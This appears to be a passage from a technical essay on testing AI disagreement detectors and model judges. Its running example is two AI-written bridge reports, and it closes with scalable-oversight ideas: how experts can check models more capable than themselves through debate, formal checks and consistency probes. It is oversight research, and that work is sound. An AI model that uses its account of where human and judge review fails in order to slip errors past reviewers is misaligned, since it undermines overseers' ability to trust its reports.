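The judge's grades of clinical significance had an agreement of 0.385 with the human ratings on 49 pairs. Li and colleagues advise using the grades to describe the whole collection, not to decide individual cases. The grades also depended on the procedure. When the judge chose a label first and rated significance in a separate call, it rated all 44 disagreements in the comparison as high.

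### The case against filtering by importance

A detector that shows only material disagreements saves reading time, but nobody sees the conflicts it wrongly discards. It can misjudge a conflict's importance even when it has the facts right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer in which three human examiners and three model judges noticed the same missing citation but disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of model judges chose different overall winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every attribute that both had clearly assessed.

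Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because they make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Small conflicts can also point to a larger one. The bridge's opening year doesn't affect the recommendation, but if one report has 1934 and the other 1951, one of the models may have read the records of a different bridge, which would make its figures for rust and load worthless too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, disagreements about particular questions often came from broader ones, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. A filter that judges each conflict separately can discard all the signs of a broader disagreement.

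An expert with limited time has to filter somehow. An engineer who can check five points and receives sixty in no particular order will probably miss most of the important ones. A detector can reduce the risk of losing an important conflict by ranking conflicts instead of deleting them. It can also record how each substitution affected the recommendation, so that the engineer can check the reasoning behind the ranking.

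A second model can then challenge the selection. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, call information relevant if adding it would change the decision. They prove that no general scoring rule can reliably make a single model report exactly the relevant information. The shortest summary must earn the top score when nothing needs adding. But the decision-maker cannot tell when the model has left out something important, so the model can always earn that score by leaving everything out. They instead reward a second model for adding information that changes the decision, and when it does, they penalise the first model by more than it could gain from brevity.

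In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help a weaker model decide which of two programs was better. When asked just for tests, it supplied nearly 14. Strong requests for brevity and relevance reduced this to just under two, but made the weaker model less accurate. Instructions that described the reward scheme led to fewer tests and higher accuracy than ordinary prompts, even though no second model took part as a challenger. Short programs are much simpler than bridge reports, and a challenger may share the first model's blind spots.

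For the bridge reports, the second model would search the low-ranked conflicts for any claim, or combination of claims, that overturns a recommendation. It should also check whether the conflicts have a common cause. If the reports differ on the opening year, the length and the number of piers, the engineer should first check whether they describe the same bridge, even if none of these conflicts affects the recommendation.

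## Testing a disagreement detector

When a detector finds no conflict between two bridge reports, a council cannot tell from that result alone whether the reports agree or the detector missed a conflict. The council can check the detector's reliability by running it on pairs of texts already known to agree or conflict. The easiest way to make such pairs is to edit a text deliberately and pair the edited version with the original.

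### Edits with a known effect

Paraphrasing a text, reordering its sentences, or changing its length or layout keeps the meaning, so the detector should still report no disagreement. Adding a negation, or changing a number or a quantifier such as "all", changes the meaning, so the verdict should change too. Suppose the original paragraph is:

> All four main girders have rust. The bridge is safe for cars. A new bridge would cost $6.2 million.

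| Edit | Edited paragraph | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and reordering | A replacement bridge would cost $6.2 million. Cars can cross the present one safely. There is rust on each of its four main girders. | No disagreement |
| Length and layout | The main findings are: (1) All four main girders have rust. (2) The bridge is safe for cars. (3) A new bridge would cost $6.2 million, that is, $6,200,000. | No disagreement |
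| Negation | All four main girders have rust. The bridge is not safe for cars. A new bridge would cost $6.2 million. | Contradiction |
| Quantifier | Some of the main girders have rust. The bridge is safe for cars. A new bridge would cost $6.2 million. | Difference of detail |

The last row shows why testers should write down the correct verdict in advance. "All four" entails "some", so a detector that reports a contradiction is wrong even though it detected the edit. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing model judges, requires a declared expected effect on the verdict for every type of edit.

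Someone also has to check the edits, because models often write them. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a model edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each would break a rule, and human reviewers had to correct 14 of them.

### An audit of equivalence judgements

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied edits like these to scientific hypotheses. AI agents wrote the hypotheses to explain unexpected experimental findings, each as a causal chain from a first molecular event to the finding. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether two hypotheses describe the same mechanism: word overlap that gives rare words more weight, embeddings, and a model judge (Claude Opus 4.6) with a written rubric.

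All three methods gave the right verdict on every reworded pair. When an edit replaced the first event in the chain, the judge called 83% of the pairs different, compared with 8% for embeddings and none for word overlap. Word overlap did no better on these tests than a program that always answers "same", so passing on reworded pairs is little evidence that a detector works unless it also passes tests where the meaning changes.

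The judge's instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of method. Without a rubric, the judge detected 38% of the replaced first events. The full rubric, which states that a different first event makes a different mechanism, raised this to 83%. A version that also had the judge compare the first event, the route and the outcome separately reached 96%. Since the rubric also defines the correct verdict, these gains mainly show that the judge applies a definition better when its instructions state it explicitly. A council could also have its judge compare cost, safety and dates separately.

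When a middle step was replaced, 13% of pairs were judged "different" with the full rubric and 21% with the step-by-step version. The rubric doesn't specify how much of the route has to change before the mechanism counts as different, so these percentages can't be read simply as success rates.

A judge that gives only an overall score can also easily miss a small change in a long text. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences. Seven models then scored the similarity of the original and altered versions from 0 to 100. All seven lowered the score most for a negation and least for a swap of "and" and "or". But among passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. Such high scores are reasonable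 for nearly identical texts, but a detector that flagged only scores below 90 would miss those conflicts.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, also deducted up to five or six points more for a change in the first half of a passage than for one in the second. Testers should therefore spread their edits through the text.

### Order, layout and chance

A disagreement detector should give the same verdict whichever text comes first. When Byun and colleagues swapped the two hypotheses in each of 180 pairs, the judge changed its verdict on five pairs, or 3%. It changed its verdict on 5.6% of the edited pairs. Repeating the comparison in the original order changed no verdicts, so the swap caused the changes.

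Running the judge repeatedly on an identical prompt is an important control for every other test. *JudgeSense* (2026) explains that a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so a test that rewords the instructions measures the combined effect of the wording and this random variation.

The random variation in verdicts can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that question. Some of this variation may have come from the order of the answers, which was random. The answers were also close in quality, so verdicts on a plain contradiction should be steadier. For pairs this close, an average of 11 repetitions was needed for the majority verdict to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

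Without a repetition test, in which models judge exact copies, it is easy to blame the wrong cause for a change in grades. Dev and colleagues had four models grade student essays from 1 to 6. The models gave the expected grade 60% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 35% to 53% of the time after changes to spacing or indentation. The researchers conclude that layout disrupts judges more than paraphrase does. But exact copies of the essays received the expected grade only 38% of the time, so layout cannot be the main problem. Their conclusion has better support on a set of harmful and harmless responses, where the rates were 50% to 62% after layout changes and 68% for exact copies. With about ten items per test, even that gap could be due to chance.

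### Why judges can agree and be wrong

Researchers often report agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Suppose two judges each call 90% of pairs "same". If they did this at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The correction can be large in practice. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the best judge on one benchmark had a raw agreement of 85% but a kappa of only 0.51.

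In the October audit, three judge models agreed with one another on 96% to 98% of pairs (kappa 0.86 to 0.94). The three comparison methods agreed less often, on 85% to 89% of pairs (kappa 0.59 to 0.74). One of those methods, word overlap, missed every replaced first event, so even fairly high agreement on a general collection of pairs can hide a method's complete failure on the pairs that matter.

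Judges also agree when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences to label as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of the wrong labels on these pairs were "contradiction". When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. Hossain and colleagues also found shared errors among ten judges, and report that the problem was even worse among the most accurate ones, including models from different companies.

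Several judges can also correctly answer a question other than the one the researcher meant to ask. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes teams of AI agents planning a trip, in which one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts. When all the agents could read one another's messages, the rate of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The other agents were mostly reporting the conflict, for instance by writing that the booking record named one city and the task another, but the rise made it look as if the error had spread.

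Three judges from different companies found a rise of 0.20 when they counted every mention of a wrong fact, but no clear change (−0.02) when they counted only what an agent itself asserted. People have not yet checked these labels. A detector could likewise confuse mentioning a figure with asserting it in a bridge report that says "An earlier survey put the cost at $6.2 million, but it left out demolition." A good test set should therefore include texts that mention a rival figure only to reject it.

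### Checks by people

Model judges can share mistakes, so researchers need to compare their verdicts with human ones. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims drawn from peer reviews meant the same thing. A person who could not see the model's verdicts judged 150 of the pairs and agreed with the model on 134 (89.3%). Agreement ranged from 84% to 94% depending on which program had extracted the claims, and was lowest for one that often produced long claims or left out context.

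A sample of 150 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Because only one person did the checking, the test also doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

The choice of people who check the detector can greatly change the test's result. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowd workers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. For the bridge reports, the people checking the detector should include an engineer, because a volunteer might not see that two differently worded load limits conflict.

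### The noise floor

The noise floor is the disagreement that a detector reports between outputs that do not differ in substance. The simplest way to measure it is to compare a text with itself. When Aksoy and colleagues did this with Gemma 4, identical passages scored 100 in more than 99% of comparisons. They then tried a seemingly more rigorous method in which the model breaks each passage into subject–relation–object triples and a program counts exact matches. Identical passages now scored only 58 on average. One sentence about naming a sloop scored 33 against itself, because the model used "the half-built sloop" as the subject once and the ship's name the other time. Passages with an altered sentence outscored identical ones about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the alteration had no effect. Any detector that splits reports into claims can have this problem.

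Comparing a text with itself leaves out the variation between a model's own answers. FiSCo, a method from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, takes this into account. The researchers built it to detect whether a model gives different advice to, say, men and women. It works as follows:

1. Collect several answers for each group.
2. Split every answer into claims, and have a model check whether each claim is entailed by the other answer in a pair.
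3. Score the pair's similarity as the share of claims, counted in both directions, that the other answer entails.
4. Compare the similarities between groups with those within groups.

The comparison uses Welch's t-test:

t = (mean between − mean within) / √(s_b²/N_b + s_w²/N_w),

where s_b and s_w are the standard deviations of the two sets of similarities, and N_b and N_w are the numbers of pairs. With ten answers per group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. If the means are 0.60 and 0.64 and both standard deviations are 0.10, t is about −2.8. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so FiSCo would report a difference between the groups.

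The similarity score matched the known answer for 91% of artificial test cases and the human label for 80% of real ones. The best results from other measures were 83% and 77%. The human labels were uncertain because agreement between annotators was low (kappa = 0.395).

The group test was less successful. Xu and colleagues tried it on groups of answers, some written for the same imaginary person and some for different people. It was right 70% of the time overall, compared with 67% for the next best method. For groups that shared a person, it was right only 63% to 67% of the time, so about a third of those comparisons were false alarms. A test at the 5% level should produce far fewer. One likely reason is that the t-test treats the 190 similarities as independent, even though they come from only 20 answers and a single unusual answer affects 19 of them.

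Byun and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling whole runs. They tested whether self-critique, in which one agent criticises a hypothesis and another revises it, changes the final hypotheses. For each of four findings, they ran the process from the same starting hypotheses five times each with zero, one and five rounds of critique. They then compared the disagreement between settings with the disagreement among runs at the same setting. For each pair of settings, they split the ten runs into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and checked how often the gap was at least as large as the one between the actual settings.

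Going from one round to five added only 1.3 percentage points of disagreement, well within the range expected by chance. About 68% of the hypotheses differed between one-round and five-round runs, but about 66% differed between runs with the same setting. A detector that ignored this noise floor would have greatly overstated the effect of the extra rounds.

Hypotheses from runs with no critique and runs with one round differed about 68% of the time. This is 34.5 points above the average disagreement within the two settings, a gap that chance does not explain. But that average combines no disagreement among runs without critique with 67% among runs with one round, so hypotheses from different settings differed hardly more than those from two one-round runs. The first round clearly made the results less repeatable, but the figures don't show that it pushed them in a consistent direction.

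A council needs several reports from each model to measure this kind of noise. Those reports also make it possible to subtract a model's disagreement with itself, as the next section explains.

### Rare conflicts and false alarms

Even a detector that passes these tests can produce mostly false alarms, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose it compares 20,000 pairs of claims, the number in eight comparisons of two 50-claim reports. If 1% of the pairs conflict, the detector catches 90% of the conflicts, and it wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs, the results are:

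| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No conflict | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| **Total** | **576** | **19,424** | **20,000** |

Only 180 of the 576 flagged pairs, or 31%, are real conflicts. The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the pairs conflicted, so a balanced test set greatly overstates the precision an engineer will see in use. Even a conflict rate of 1% may be too high. The texts that Hossain and Karmaker collected had about two conflicts among 1,100 possible sentence pairs, or roughly 0.2%. At that rate, only 8% of the flagged pairs would be real conflicts.

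Reducing false alarms would improve the detector much more than catching the last few conflicts. If it caught every conflict, the share of flagged pairs that really conflict would rise from 31% to only 34%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless pairs, that share would rise to 65%.

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can estimate how many conflicts there really are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

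true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1),

where specificity is the share of harmless pairs that the detector correctly leaves alone. In the example, the flagged share is 576 / 20,000 = 0.0288, and the formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, the correct 1%. It doesn't identify which of the flagged pairs are real.

The estimate is only as accurate as the measured error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a judge that looked for similar comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. In a check against known answers, the judge had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. That is a false match rate of 3.2%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 9%. If nearly all of the 65,704 pairs were dissimilar, the judge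 could have made anywhere from a few hundred to almost 6,000 false matches.

Testers therefore need many harmless pairs as well as conflicts. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless pairs could still have a false alarm rate of 1%, which would mean about 200 false alarms among the 20,000 pairs.

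## Using detected disagreement to direct expert review

A list of conflicts helps a council only if checking them is a good use of an engineer's time. The argument that it is has three premises:

1. Models make different mistakes, so when one report is wrong, the other is usually not wrong in the same way.
2. The difference between the reports shows up as a conflict that a detector can find.
3. Once a detector has located the conflict, an expert can settle it.

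When each premise holds only part of the time, the success rates multiply. Suppose Report B differs from Report A on 40% of Report A's mistakes, a detector finds 60% of those conflicts, and the engineer correctly settles 90% of the conflicts it finds. The review then corrects only about 22% of Report A's mistakes (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9).

### Mistakes that models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for a false claim that two models both accept. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

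FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so comparing the models misses half of the better model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on short claims with known answers. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's hidden states. Both models in a pair accepted about 9% of false claims according to the probes, and 13% to 15% according to their own yes-or-no answers. With probes, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the better model's errors. It is unclear how well these results carry over to reports, where two models have many more ways to be wrong and are less likely to invent the same figure.

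Numerical estimates can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster a similar error.

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly. Repeated answers from one model are also no substitute for a second model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that on hard science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong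 48% of the time.

Comparing how well models' responses compress together may be a better way to choose models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much space a program saved by compressing two models' responses together, after adjusting for the responses' length and the characters they used. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses shared less structure also gave the same wrong answers less often, although the average correlation was only −0.22. Differences in meaning between the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once they accounted for compression.

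### More models, more conflicts

Adding models makes it less likely that all of them are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote discards a lone correct answer, but a disagreement detector would flag it, so shared errors harm expert review less than they harm voting.

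Models are more likely to all fail on the same question when it is open-ended. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested up to 67 models from 21 providers. No model solved 17 of the 330 maths problems. On 79 graduate-level science questions, every model failed on ten when they had to write their own answers, but on almost none when they could choose from four options. The models may still have disagreed on some of those ten, because they could have been wrong in different ways.

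Adding models gives experts more disagreements to review. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models with web search rated 997 claims from the company's users on a five-step scale from "True" to "False". Depending on the pair, two models gave different verdicts on 24% to 51% of the claims. An expert who checked every claim on which the five were not unanimous would review 63%. Reviewing only claims with verdicts at least two steps apart would reduce the share to 23%, and reviewing only those rated "True" by one model and "False" by another would reduce it to 3%. The study has no answer key, so the number of errors each rule would miss is unknown.

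An expert should also check some claims on which the reports agree. In one test by Gorbett and colleagues, about 10% of the claims that both probes accepted were false. Among the tenth of these claims on which the probes were least certain, 23% were false. A council without access to the models' internals could instead ask the engineer to check the agreed claims that matter most to the recommendation, such as the loss of steel in row 1 of the bridge table.

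### Subtracting a model's disagreement with itself

Two models can also disagree by chance, because each model's own answers vary. Noorani and colleagues correct for this when deciding whether to replace a weak model's answer with a stronger model's. Their score, corrected disagreement, is the chance that the strong model's answer differs from the weak model's, minus the chance that two of the strong model's answers differ from each other.

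The score comes from estimating how much the stronger model would help. Let q(y) be the probability that answer y is correct, s(y) the probability that the strong model gives it, and w the weak model's answer. Using the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer by

gain = Σ q(y) s(y) − q(w), summed over the possible answers y.

Nobody knows q without an answer key, so Noorani and colleagues put s in its place:

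gain ≈ Σ s(y)² − s(w) = [1 − s(w)] − [1 − Σ s(y)²].

The first bracket is the strong model's disagreement with the weak answer, and the second is its disagreement with itself. The result is exact if the strong model gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct.

Suppose the model behind Report B is the stronger one, and the council samples it many times on two questions:

| Question | Strong model's answers | Weak answer | Differs from weak answer | Differs from itself | Corrected disagreement |
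|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should the town do in 2027? | Replace 0.5, repair 0.3, close 0.2 | Replace | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| What would a new bridge cost? | $9.4 million 0.9, $6.2 million 0.1 | $6.2 million | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

For the recommendation, the strong model's self-disagreement is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. Its answers differ from each other more often than they differ from the weak model's, so a new one would probably be no improvement. For cost, the strong model's answers are nearly always consistent with each other and nearly always contradict the weak model's, so the score supports using the strong model's answer.

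In experiments, Noorani and colleagues trained small predictors to estimate both terms from the question and the weak answer, which avoids running the strong model on every question. The table shows overall accuracy when the strong model took over the 10% of questions with the highest scores:

| Task | Weak model alone | Uncorrected disagreement | Corrected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 38.0% | 41.8% | 45.2% |
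| Database queries (Spider) | 49.9% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| Programming (AceCode) | 44.7% | 48.4% | 48.6% |

The correction clearly helped on maths but made little difference on the other two tasks. It also helped agents in a simulated web shop, where the strong model was very capable. The benefit was not statistically significant in a tool-use test where the strong model struggled.

All these questions went to a stronger model, but a different score is best when they go to a human. If an engineer has the same chance h of being right on every question, the gain from consulting them is h − q(w), or roughly h − s(w), so the ranking depends only on uncorrected disagreement. With h = 0.9, consulting the engineer would raise the estimated chance of a correct recommendation by 0.4, even though the corrected score is negative. Questions that the strong model answers inconsistently may therefore be the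 ones that need human review.

The council should still subtract self-disagreement that comes from the detector misreading paraphrases. It can read a few pairs of reports from the same model to see whether the detector misread them or they recommend different things. If they recommend different things, the engineer should know.

### A signal that needs no second answer

The method that Gorbett and Jana proposed in March 2026 is cheaper because the second model only has to process the first model's answer. Cross-model perplexity measures how unlikely the second model finds that answer:

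CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(t)), summed over the answer's T tokens,

where p(t) is the probability that the second model gives to token t after the question and the preceding tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this predicted wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For pairs of models with a clear difference in accuracy, having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two matched was hardly better on MMLU (0.76 against 0.75). On multi-step school maths problems, it was much better (0.90 against 0.62). None of the models had more than eight billion parameters.

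The signal disappears when the second model shares the first one's mistake. For one pair of models with almost the same accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Unusual wording can also raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

Perplexity also works less well on long reports because it averages over every token. If one wrong figure in a 1,000-token report lowers the probability of a single token from 0.5 to 0.001, the perplexity of the whole report rises by only 0.6%. A program would have to check individual tokens to find the figure, and even then it would flag an unlikely passage without giving the engineer a competing claim to check.

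### Testing whether review would help

A signal that is good at finding errors can still be a poor guide to where help is useful. Pishehvar and colleagues showed this in October 2026 by testing when a small model should pass school maths problems to a larger one. Semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, but this fell to 0.73 for the mistakes that the larger model would have corrected. Both models were wrong on 43% of the problems, and the small model's answers don't show whether the larger one would do better. In a small trial with questions about obscure facts, both were wrong 72% of the time, so there was little point in passing them on.

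They also recommend working out how much a perfect signal could help. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, choosing the better model for each problem would have raised accuracy by only two percentage points over always using the larger model, so no signal could have helped much. Small pilots can also be misleading. A combined signal that looked mildly useful on 15 questions did no better than chance on 100.

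A council can run a similar check before it relies on a detector. The engineer could review a sample of flagged and unflagged claims and record how often the review corrects an error in each group. Comparing the two groups shows whether the detector does better than choosing claims at random. If the engineer cannot tell whether the flagged claims are correct, a better detector will not help.

### When the models know more than the expert

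The argument's last premise becomes weaker as models become more capable than the people checking them. One reason is that the expert may not see a conflict. Suppose one report says that each girder can withstand a bending moment of at most 900 kilonewton-metres, and another says that each can carry 26 tonnes at the middle of its 20-metre span. A load P at the middle of a simply supported span L produces a bending moment of PL/4, and 26 tonnes weighs about 255 kilonewtons. The second report therefore implies that each girder can withstand 1,275 kilonewton-metres, which contradicts the first. An engineer would probably notice this, but a councillor would not. If the reports relied on methods the engineer had never learned, the engineer would be no more likely to notice than the councillor.

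A comparator can miss the conflict for the same reason. Neither sentence contains a negation, and the two don't give different figures for the same quantity, so an NLI model could easily label the pair neutral.

Even an expert who sees the conflict may not know which side is right. In debates that Jiang and colleagues staged, small models did no better than chance at judging which of two stronger models was right. This is only a rough analogy for expert review, because human experts have tools and colleagues that those judges lacked.

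Detected disagreement can narrow the question put to an expert. Someone who cannot judge a whole argument may be able to judge one step of it. A weak referee can settle a dispute between two powerful servers by carrying out only the step on which they disagree. Vernie and Grabmair reduced a disagreement between two formal versions of a law to one concrete case for a lawyer to decide. This approach works only if the dispute comes down to a question the expert can answer, such as the price of steel. A dispute over which of two unfamiliar methods suits a bridge may not reduce to such a question.

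Some narrow questions require no knowledge of the subject. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, anyone can tell that the models share an error, even without knowing the right answer. A councillor could ask each model separately whether a new bridge would cost more than $7 million and whether it would cost $7 million or less.

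In three of the four sets of claims tested, this check would have exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their yes-or-no answers, after adjusting for their tendency to say yes. It would have missed the rest because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is as consistent as a correct answer. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would rarely fail the check, even if it was often wrong.

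**Formal checking.** When a claim can be stated in a formal language, a computer can verify an argument that no expert could follow. The expert then only has to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended claim, though even that can be difficult, as El Louadi's examples show. Formal checking is also little help with most of the bridge reports. A computer could verify the calculation of the bending moment, but not how much steel remains after rusting.

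A more capable model could act as a judge, looking for conflicts that the expert would miss and explaining them. Gorbett and colleagues found some support for this. They trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two less accurate probes had both accepted, and it had an AUROC of 0.82. More accurate probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, achieved 0.90 on the same claims. The detector's AUROC also fell to about 0.65 on unfamiliar sets of claims.

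Adding more judges of similar ability is much less effective. The nine models that Kohli tested provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the last four contributed almost nothing. On one set of sentence pairs, the best single model was right 84% of the time, while a majority vote of the nine was right only 78% of the time.

If the models answer the hardest questions more accurately than the expert, the expert can't identify the best judge by grading verdicts on those questions. The expert can instead test judges on easier conflicts, including ones planted for the purpose, and on questions whose answers will become known later, such as the price that contractors quote. A judge that fails these tests is unsuitable, but one that passes may still be wrong about conflicts the expert can't check, and it may share the mistakes of the models that wrote the reports.
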